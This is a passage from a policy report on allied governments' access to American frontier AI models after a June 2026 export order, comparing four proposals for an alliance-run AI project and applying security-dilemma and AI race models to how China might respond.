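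The institute could do little about it either way. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

As of December 2026, allied governments can use many of the best American models, but sometimes later than Americans and for fewer purposes. ENISA's terms would not satisfy a defence ministry that wanted to use Mythos as the National Security Agency reportedly does.

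### The G7 meeting and the Ankara summit

The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. The six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that the allies' financial systems were interconnected, so they would all gain if each could use the best models safely (The National, 2026).

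A diplomatic source cited in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) said the partners might have been countries or companies. Such a scheme would have given partners access to American models, but not necessarily any say in how the United States controlled those models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the leaders' meeting with the AI companies produced nothing conclusive.

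NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the order ended. Before the summit, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, expected allies to discuss access in private, because they avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The US senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access, but the State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. These accounts come from TNW's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Because NATO decides by consensus, it is a poor place to settle a dispute between the United States, which controls the technology, and the many allies that want it.

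Relations between specialists held up better. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between the European and American cyber communities remained strong after years of joint operations.

### Plans for sovereign models

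Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a news site. In Britain, a coalition that includes the arms manufacturers BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. The German defence company Helsing and the French developer Mistral have allied to build military AI.

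Canada and Germany launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, four months before the order, to work together on AI and reduce their dependence on outside suppliers. The Commission and the British coalition also announced their plans so close to the order that it could not have been the original cause. The order's main effect was probably to make existing plans easier to defend. RUSI thinks it strengthened the push for sovereign AI but doubts that the push will bring real independence.

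None of these projects has yet replaced the leading American models. The German Marshall Fund article describes full technological sovereignty as unachievable and predicts that Europe will use home-grown systems for more of its national security data while businesses continue to use American technology. France's domestic intelligence agency had already said in June that it would replace Palantir's data software with a French product. But changing data software is much easier for a government than training a frontier model, so the switch is weak evidence on whether Europe could manage without Mythos.

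China may also gain. The best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and many are free to download. A country that fears losing access to American models can run a Chinese one on its own computers. Few NATO defence ministries would do so for secret work, but the option weakens the commercial case for a more expensive allied model.

### Joining Pax Silica during the cut-off

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things needed for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among its first partners. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. They agreed to help protect the supply chain for American AI while the order still kept them from using two of its newest products.

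This was less contradictory than it sounds, because European companies need secure supplies of chips and minerals whichever models they use, and staying out of the group would not have restored access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said governments were concluding that they would join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

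Pax Silica also suggests that allies have bargaining power, because American developers depend on them for parts of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund article argues that export controls on frontier AI will not work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. In a bloc-level AI project, these countries could ask for a guaranteed right to use the model in return for their equipment. They would have to bargain together, because a country that threatened to withhold supplies by itself would invite American pressure.

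### Were the allies the target?

There is a good case that the order was a domestic security measure not aimed at allies, although many Europeans took it as proof that they cannot rely on American AI. Americans lost both models too. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled it out. The government had no established process for recalling an AI model, so it used the export controls it already had, which separate foreigners from Americans by design. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without any export order.

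The way access was restored fits this explanation less well. Once Lutnick decided safeguards were adequate for some users, he could have put allied governments on his list, but he approved only American institutions. The complaint about the South Korean company suggests officials had thought about foreign partners and regarded some as a risk. President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe had to be "very careful", which does not suggest he regretted the effect on allies. The decision on Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence, because Anthropic made it and nobody has shown that the US government asked for it.

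The most likely explanation is that a security scare prompted the order and that the government gave little weight to allies' interests when carrying it out. A defence ministry may find this harder to guard against than deliberate punishment. Turkey could have kept its place in the F-35 programme by giving up its Russian missiles, but Britain had done nothing to cause the June order and could not have avoided it by being a better ally.

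Still, "proof" is too strong, because the order lasted less than three weeks and hardly anyone could have come to depend on models that were three days old. If allied forces used a model every day, cutting them off would do much more damage, including to American troops fighting beside them, so Washington would have more reason to hesitate. Allies that fly the F-35 have the same partial protection against being cut off.

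A treaty could give the members of a joint project firmer rights than Anthropic's customers had, but it would have to protect them from orders like this one. Congress had to vote to pass the McMahon Act, while Lutnick needed only to send a letter, under powers he said he already had. Members would want an exemption from licensing written into American law, and it would have to cover people as well as technology. Otherwise a similar order could shut allied engineers out of their own project overnight, as this one did to Anthropic's foreign staff.

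A member's own copy of the weights would have kept working throughout June. But the letter also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country, so the US government might still have claimed some control over who could use that copy.

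## Proposals for an AI project run by an alliance

The June order showed allied governments how little they can count on as customers. Several researchers have designed projects that allies would join as members instead, and four of the designs are detailed enough to compare. In January 2026 Forethought published a draft treaty for a project in which the United States would hold just over half of the votes. Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted online the next year, is for a partnership of governments and companies in which Washington would make the decisions. The other two projects would not include the United States. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written within days of the June order, Leicht (2026) works out what such a partnership would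 need.

| | Forethought | Belfield | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea; others may buy in | US, allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia; leading companies | EU, Canada, Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea if they wish | "AI bridge powers" outside the US and China; no list |
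| Money | No total; founders pay in proportion to their shares | No total; spending grows in steps after a pilot | About $500 billion over four years | Tens of billions for infrastructure; no total |
| Who decides | Governments, by weighted vote | The US, after consulting allies | Company leaders, with a senior official from each government as go-between | Left to the founders |
| Data centres | Half in the US, half in other founding states | US | Spread among members | Several sites |

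Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, the "Five Eyes", already share intelligence. The other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan does too, but it would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. The project would be more open to rivals than a military alliance is. The treaty would let China buy shares later, like any other country, and a country that stayed out would still receive some of the profits as long as it did not train frontier models without permission or attack members. The members would end all AI-related trade with any country that broke these conditions.

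### What 52 per cent of the votes can decide

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The proposal reserves another 10 per cent for countries that keep to the conditions and offers the remaining 23 per cent to other governments, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and individuals would get none.

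A simple majority settles ordinary matters, so Washington could decide those alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. They include which company develops the model, when to deploy it, whether to release the weights and how to amend the treaty.

The number of allied votes the United States would need depends on who buys the shares on offer. If companies buy them, the votes attached to those shares disappear and everyone else's votes count for more.

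| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' only (67 points) | 78% | Nothing |
| Founders' and 11 points sold to governments (78) | 67% | Nothing |
| Founders' and all 23 points sold to governments (90) | 58% | 8 points |
| All shares, including the reserved ones (100) | 52% | 14.7 points |

The treaty does not make clear whether the reserved shares carry votes. It ties votes to ownership, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members. If the reserved shares carry no votes, and companies and individuals buy at least 12 of the 23 points, the United States will have two-thirds of the votes by itself. The only remaining check would be the rule that six founders must agree to a major decision, which would let any four allies block it.

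That rule appears in the main proposal but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, the United States might be able to release the weights, or rewrite the treaty itself, without any ally's support. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought presents as unfinished work, but an ally would want to correct it before signing. With or without the rule, the allies could block some decisions but could not pass any without the United States.

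The plan deliberately gives allies a narrow role. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries need meaningful influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project, and leaving daily business to the United States makes the plan more feasible. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid for one in proportion to their shares, the eight allies would owe a total of $150 billion.

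### The precedent of Intelsat

Forethought took this voting system from Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and needed another 12.5 points from other members to pass important decisions. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

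The United States accepted a cap of 40 per cent when permanent Intelsat agreements replaced the first ones in 1973. The proposed AI treaty also provides for renegotiation, within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But the Americans agreed to lose influence over Intelsat partly because everyone expected their technical lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to make the same concession if AI widened the lead of whoever was ahead.

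Intelsat was a success, reaching global coverage in five years, but it did not replace national military systems. The Pentagon wanted to use the network for everything except classified communication, for which armed forces launched separate satellites. Intelsat also had trouble obtaining technical information from the military programmes because of ITAR. Forethought offers this history as evidence that allies can share a technology with military uses. It is also evidence that sharing the commercial part of a technology does not remove the military motive for building separate national systems.

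### Split keys and shared kill switches

Votes would matter little if the United States could take the finished model and leave. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders agree.

A standard technique called secret sharing could do this. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a more complicated curve called a polynomial of degree five. A computer can choose such a curve so that the height where it crosses the vertical axis is the encryption key, then give each of the nine founders a different point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about it.

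This protects a stored model well but a running one much less. Chips can only work with decrypted weights, so once six founders had agreed to use the model, the state hosting the data centre would have a usable copy on its territory. The weights would be exposed even earlier, during training, because the data centre has to produce them before anyone can split the key. Some chips can hide the contents of their memory from the machine's owner, but a government with physical possession of the chips, time and help from their designer might defeat that protection. Abecassis and colleagues give a similar warning about renting foreign data centres, though they think better hardware security could change their assessment. Here, the country hosting half the data centres would also be home to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

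The kill switches have the same purpose. Leaders of every founding state would be able to shut down the data centres if, for example, the United States seized control of them after achieving AGI. A switch that sends a "stop" signal is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the connection. Belfield describes a more robust method in which each chip needs another party to renew its electronic approval regularly, so cutting the connection would slow or stop the chips. Another method would prevent a training run from starting until every party had approved it.

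A determined host could still alter or replace the chips, so these measures would probably slow a seizure and make it obvious, but not prevent it. Keeping half of the data centres on allied soil would offer better protection, because the United States could not quietly take those over. If at least six of the eight allies combined their parts of the key, they could keep running the model there, although they would struggle to improve it without the American developer.

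Kill switches are also dangerous in a system that armed forces rely on. Any of nine governments could turn off a model that the other eight were using in a war, and a spy who obtained one government's access could do the same. Any member of the Multilateral Force could likewise have prevented the force from firing its missiles. The founders could reduce the danger by letting each government disable only its own share of the chips, but then no single government could stop a seizure.

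### Consultation without votes

Belfield thinks the United States would not accept a structure in which allies could outvote it. The US government would make the decisions, as in the F-35 programme, and allies would influence them by arguing or threatening to withdraw. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

Allies could use the model over a network, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors from a proposed international AI agency would check that licence holders did not copy the weights or modify the model in dangerous ways. A defence ministry with such a licence would be more independent than most F-35 operators, because it could adapt the model at home within the limits set by the licence.

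Threatening to withdraw would give a member limited leverage. If the pilot went well, the project would get priority for the newest chips, and perhaps eventually the exclusive right to buy them. A member that left would then lose both the next model and the chips it needed to train its own. Allies have more leverage before they join, particularly the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies the chip industry needs. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to build a model without the United States, but considers this very much a second-best option, since Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China.

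### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht takes that second-best course seriously, arguing that if frontier AI brings decisive military and economic advantages and the United States cannot be trusted to share it, allies need their own frontier model, whatever the cost. His budget covers four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
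| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and converted public supercomputers for the first months | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, and claims only the right order of magnitude. For instance, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at the salaries he gives. According to Reed's notes on an interview with him, Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

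Defection could destroy the project even if its members raised enough money. The United States could offer a member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht thinks Britain would be an obvious target and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join at all. He proposes that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, with no easy way to take it back. As with a similar rule planned for the Multilateral Force, this would make leaving more expensive but also make governments more reluctant to join.

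The project would also have to buy its chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues assume in a note that this will remain possible. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the US government blocked chip sales to the project, members would withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby the government to allow the sales. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up leverage that could otherwise help allies negotiate access to American models. The shield would be much stronger if it included Asian memory chips, but he thinks Japan and South Korea are among the countries least likely to join.

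Leicht proposes an ownership model based on Airbus, the company that European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Taxpayers would carry the early risk, own the resulting company and perhaps sell part of it later. A Taipei Times article (2025) instead uses the Airbus comparison to propose an international lab that would make its models freely available. That could reduce dependence on American companies, but it would give allies no military advantage, since their rivals could use the same models.

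Leicht estimates that a finished frontier model would be useful for about three months, whereas an airliner stays in service for decades. The project would then need a successor and, without the American companies' revenue, more subsidies to pay for it. He admits that governments are unlikely to agree to any of this. He would prefer allies to supply the American industry with chip equipment, manufacturing and data centres in exchange for access.

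### Tens of billions or hundreds

Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading chip cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. If the cost of training kept growing at the same rate, a run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion, less than 4% of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects. Belfield's range for that year, $10–100 billion, includes the $38 billion figure, but its upper end is only a tenth of Forethought's. None of these estimates is very reliable, because each extends a short trend several years ahead.

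The *Blueprint*'s figures differ from Leicht's partly because they cover one training run and one cluster, whereas his budget includes four years of experiments, salaries and political costs. They also disagree about whether a newcomer can catch up cheaply. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and want the partnership to bet on new methods. Leicht replies that the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models leave out most of the experiments, and that a richer lab would probably find any new method first.

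The *Blueprint*'s most hopeful argument is about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who have already moved to American companies and might return, but it doesn't measure how many would. Leicht expects the project to pay its most senior recruits hundreds of millions of dollars each.

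Current spending suggests that the larger budget is more realistic. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon site in Indiana. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, in which security and control matter more than cost. A government project would not have to match all of that spending, because the American companies also need computing power to serve a vast number of customers. Leicht's budget comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the estimate for those companies.

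Some critics think spending on a public AI lab would be wasted. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public lab would stay two or three generations behind unless the leading developers paused. Someone who co-wrote one "CERN for AI" proposal says in a comment on the Silicon Continent blog that they have moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier.

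Opinions also differ on what the partnership would be worth if it never reached the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues still expect useful results, such as trained engineers, data centres and good datasets. Leicht considers a second-best model almost pointless. He argues that if the United States restricts the best models, a weaker one does not make up for them, and if it shares them, buying access is cheaper. This argument is too sweeping for defence, since he accepts that a slightly older model under a country's own control is useful where security matters more than performance, as it does in much secret military work.

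### Bureaucracy and the choice of sites

Forethought lists bureaucracy as one of the main disadvantages of an international project compared with a purely American one, because slow decisions could leave it behind its competitors. All four proposals try to keep governments away from technical work. Forethought would hire an existing developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Belfield would have companies build the system while the US government found land and power and kept it secure. Leicht would give a small group of founders control of the company and limit ministers' representatives to passing messages and settling political problems. The *Blueprint* asks for "agile" governance but leaves most of the details to the members.

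Keeping politics out of decisions about where to build would be harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months to start operating in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs a fairly small American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime. More than a year after the European Union announced its programme for large AI data centres, construction had not begun. Putting half of the computing power outside the United States would protect allies against a seizure, but if it went to the slower countries, the project might reach the frontier too late. Finland and Canada do well in the same comparison, so members could avoid some of the delay if they accepted fewer sites at home.

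*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting investors from many countries buy into an AI company that works under rules set by its home government, instead of creating a new intergovernmental body. The paper argues that this is more practical than copying Intelsat or CERN, especially if AGI arrives soon. An ally's investors would share in the profits, but its defence ministry would still be a customer of the company.

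### How a model differs from an aircraft

The F-35 partners paid for development together and then had to pay for every aircraft. An extra copy of an AI model costs almost nothing, although running it takes chips and electricity. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's website by supporters of the *Blueprint*, compares training to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Allies can share the cost of training and then each run the model separately, without disputes over assembly lines.

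AI models become outdated quickly, so the lasting benefit of membership is access to the next version. Forethought's proposed treaty does not guarantee that access. Members would receive profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips, but they would have access only to models that the project has decided to offer.

Private companies build both the F-35 and advanced AI. Lockheed Martin sells the F-35 only to governments, but the leading AI developers have large civilian markets, so they can refuse a government's terms. Belfield estimates that nationalising these developers at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and expects the US government to seek a partnership instead. Much of their know-how is in the heads of a few thousand employees. Leicht proposes hiring from American labs, partly to learn their methods. He describes this as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage,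 and expects it to become harder as labs tell employees less about their colleagues' work.

A new AI developer also needs its competitors' products, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can design a fighter without using a competitor's. AI agents now do much of the work in leading labs, so Leicht budgets $3 billion to buy access to foreign agents until the project has its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival systems.

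Finally, the same AI model can plan deliveries for a factory or for an army. Members of a shared AI project would therefore have to decide whether the model was a weapon, a question that does not arise for governments buying the F-35. The four proposals say little about this.

### Whether armed forces could use the models

The two designs that would do most to restrict national projects offer allies the least control over military use. Under Forethought's treaty, the project exists to benefit humanity and prevent "destructive or destabilising" applications, and members promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of well-behaved non-members. These terms would rule out aggression but not necessarily defence. The treaty does not mention members' armed forces. It lists deploying a model as a major decision, but not choosing who may use the model afterwards, so a simple majority would presumably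 decide that. Washington could then let its own forces use the model and deny access to Germany's.

Under the treaty, members could still freely train their own models, including military ones, with up to 10²⁷ calculations. Larger models, including those for defence, would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that they could not do much of the work of AI research. The treaty does not list this approval as a major decision, so the United States might be able to license a large military model for itself with its own votes. An ally could lose the right to build such a model and still have reasons to want one, although Forethought suggests, in a discussion of the Intelsat paper, that membership would remove countries' incentive to develop frontier AI themselves.

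Belfield does not say whether allied forces could use the joint model. The comparison with the F-35 implies that they could, but on American terms, since the United States would have the first and best access and gain the most for its defence. A defence ministry might qualify as one of the licensed public agencies. The proposal would not ban national projects, but its allocation of chips would gradually draw them into the partnership. Governments could still train smaller models, and the proposal makes no separate provision for military models.

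Leicht's proposal comes closest to an openly military project. He describes the new company as "a vital defence contractor", expects member governments to be its first main customers, and allows for secure data centres in individual countries for national security work. No outside government could bar a member's forces from using the model. He does not explain whether one member could block another, as Germany did with Eurofighter exports. The coalition would take over public supercomputers, and companies such as Mistral could choose to join, but members would not have to stop their own military AI work.

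Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their partnership. They also warn against basing defence planning on models whose owners can withdraw permission to use them, and note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. Yet they let the founders decide the terms of access to the partnership's own model, which could be kept on central computers, licensed to members or released by publishing its weights. Publishing the weights would ensure that members' forces had access, but would also make the model available to all other forces.

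## How rival powers respond to an alliance project

A rival power would have to react to an allied AI project without knowing exactly how the members' armed forces used it. China, for example, could train larger models, cut corners on safety, steal the technology, try to divide the members or ask for talks. Theory gives some idea of when each response is likely. China's reactions to earlier allied programmes provide evidence, although none of those programmes produced a frontier model.

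### Telling defence from attack

Jervis called a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a country but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Fortresses and fixed guns meet this standard, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Many others are ambiguous because their role largely depends on how an army uses them. Egypt, for example, needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

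Governments also judge a rival's intentions by the quantity of arms it seeks. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to hold Japan to 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan asked for 70. The Japanese spokesman argued that if the Americans insisted on 60, people would think the United States wanted to be able to attack.

A frontier model fails both tests. It can act across a border as easily as at home, and if it finds software flaws that nobody else knows about, it is most effective when used by surprise. As for quantity, Forethought proposes that its project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead. The lead is meant to gain time for caution, but a Chinese official could reason as the Japanese spokesman did.

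Jervis combined his two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell them apart | Arms races are likely, and fear tempts states to strike first | States still alarm each other but can afford to react slowly |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | The safest world |

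AI belongs in the top row, but it is uncertain which column it belongs in. A model that finds software flaws favours defenders who can repair their systems quickly, but it favours attackers where a hospital or power station still runs old programs.

Two nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack, so Jervis counted anything that might prevent retaliation as offensive, including some ways of hunting submarines. The AUKUS software that picks out submarines from sonobuoy recordings looks defensive to Australia, but Chinese leaders could see it as a step towards disarming China, which keeps part of its nuclear force in submarines. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming strike reliable, because the defender can use decoys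 and move its forces about. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right, Chinese leaders who thought such a strike was becoming possible might respond as though it were.

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are virtually indistinguishable. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking so closely that they would learn commercial and military secrets. They propose that the leading states and companies agree to mark military systems, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. An openly military project would partly achieve this, since its military purpose would be public. But China still could not tell from the label whether the members meant to defend themselves or attack.

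Members could offer better evidence by how they used the model. If it found a flaw in widely used software, they could publish the repair for everyone, including China. This signal would be credible because the members' own spies could no longer exploit the flaw. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can show peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. AI does not meet the first condition, so convincing reassurance would probably require the alliance to give up something useful.

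Jervis also observed that coalitions of roughly equal states usually defend the existing order, because after a conquest the victors would quarrel over the gains. A single dominant nation was behind most great campaigns of expansion. Leicht's coalition of middle powers would therefore look less threatening than Forethought's project or Belfield's, in which the United States would be far stronger than any other member.

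The security dilemma argument assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being surprised to find that Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If the United States and China want incompatible things, such as different futures for Taiwan, better signals about AI will not remove the conflict.

### A model of the race

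In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves every team with nothing.

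A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, but at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The runner-up has two options:

- It can hold back. The leader wins and its AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
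- It can overtake by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*. The leader wants as much safety (*s*) as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or full safety if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (*e*).

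If the leading state pools its efforts with its allies, it increases its lead but also makes the rival more afraid of losing.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Alliance, rival no more hostile | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Alliance, rival much more hostile | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In the last row, the lead grows by 50 per cent but enmity grows by 80 per cent, so the alliance takes fewer precautions than the single state. Pooling improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity. Here the lead would need to reach 0.36 to keep safety at 0.40. The rule stops applying once the lead exceeds enmity, because the leader is then taking every precaution.

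Only the runner-up's enmity matters in this calculation. An alliance could therefore gain safety by making its victory more tolerable to China, without increasing its lead. With a lead of 0.3, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise safety from 0.33 to 0.50. Forethought's offer of profits and protection to well-behaved outsiders would reduce China's enmity if China believed it.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams because the average gap between the first and second teams is larger when there are fewer of them. But most American allies have no team near the front, and a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95 and a Chinese one has 0.8. If the Americans merge, the lead over the next team rises from 0.05 to 0.2, even if the merged team is no more capable than the better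 of the two. A purely American project could therefore widen the lead as much as an allied one.

Allies would have to add something else, such as money, engineers or chipmaking machines. They could also widen the lead by refusing to sell those machines to China. That would probably antagonise China more than almost anything else they could do, because it would hold China back directly.

### What the model leaves out

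The model's numbers illustrate an argument and are not predictions. Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small change in the assumed figures would reverse the example's result. The model also treats enmity as fixed and equal among all teams, but in practice a larger lead may make a rival more hostile. Jervis warned that if one state makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than the others, they will fear that it can use its strength against them and will arm in response.

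In the model, the runner-up can respond only by cutting safety. A real government could also spend more, steal the leader's work or attack its data centres. Mueller thinks a state losing the race might accept heavy damage to its own AI if it could damage the leader's even more. He considers small or deniable attacks the hardest to deter. Spreading an allied project over several countries would make it harder to destroy, but an attacker might hope that the alliance would not go to war over a data centre in one of its smaller members.

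The prize in the model is a single invention that one team wins once. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) instead models teams that develop AI over many rounds and copy whatever strategy has been doing well. In their model, if a team can reach supremacy quickly, those that ignore safety win and society is worse off. If supremacy takes longer, this is not always true, and strict rules can do harm by slowing useful work. An alliance that advertised its project as the way to a quick and decisive victory could therefore encourage the disregard for safety that it feared. Mueller similarly advises a country in the lead not to oversell what AI can do in war.

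In standard economic models of contests, allies do worse than expected because each leaves some of the effort to the others and because they must still divide the prize if they win. Konrad and Kovenock named this the "alliance formation puzzle" in 2009. The lead of 0.3 in the example assumes that pooling works, but NATO members paid even DIANA's small bills late, and the Eurofighter partners spent years bargaining. If pooling fails, an alliance could frighten China without becoming much more capable.

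Researchers disagree about whether openness helps. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent if no capabilities are known and 80 per cent if all are public. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. She is concerned with governments that misjudge each other and go to war, whereas the model deals with accidents. An alliance that published its progress could make such a war less likely but an accident more likely.

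### China's campaign against AUKUS

Within a day of the AUKUS announcement in September 2021, China's foreign ministry said the pact would harm regional peace, intensify the arms race and damage efforts against nuclear proliferation. China then had the matter placed on the agenda of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. In February 2022 China and Russia expressed serious concern about the pact in a joint statement. That September China proposed a resolution criticising the pact at the agency's annual conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

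These complaints depended on the technology being shared between allies. Two countries with nuclear weapons were offering Australia, which has none, submarine reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. China could not have made the same case against the United States for building more submarines for its own navy. The Soviet campaign against the Multilateral Force also centred on what an ally without nuclear weapons would receive.

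There is much less evidence of a military response. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by mid-2024. But researchers found China's large new missile fields on satellite images in the summer of 2021, before AUKUS became public, and China was already enlarging its submarine fleet by then. In early 2025, three Chinese naval vessels sailed around Australia and held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea. This may have been a warning, though China called the exercises lawful and did not present them as a response to AUKUS.

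China has said little about Pillar II's AI trials. It may consider small target-detection models unimportant, or it may gain more diplomatically by talking about submarines. Either way, we cannot infer from this how it would react to a frontier model.

### Stealth fighters and stolen data

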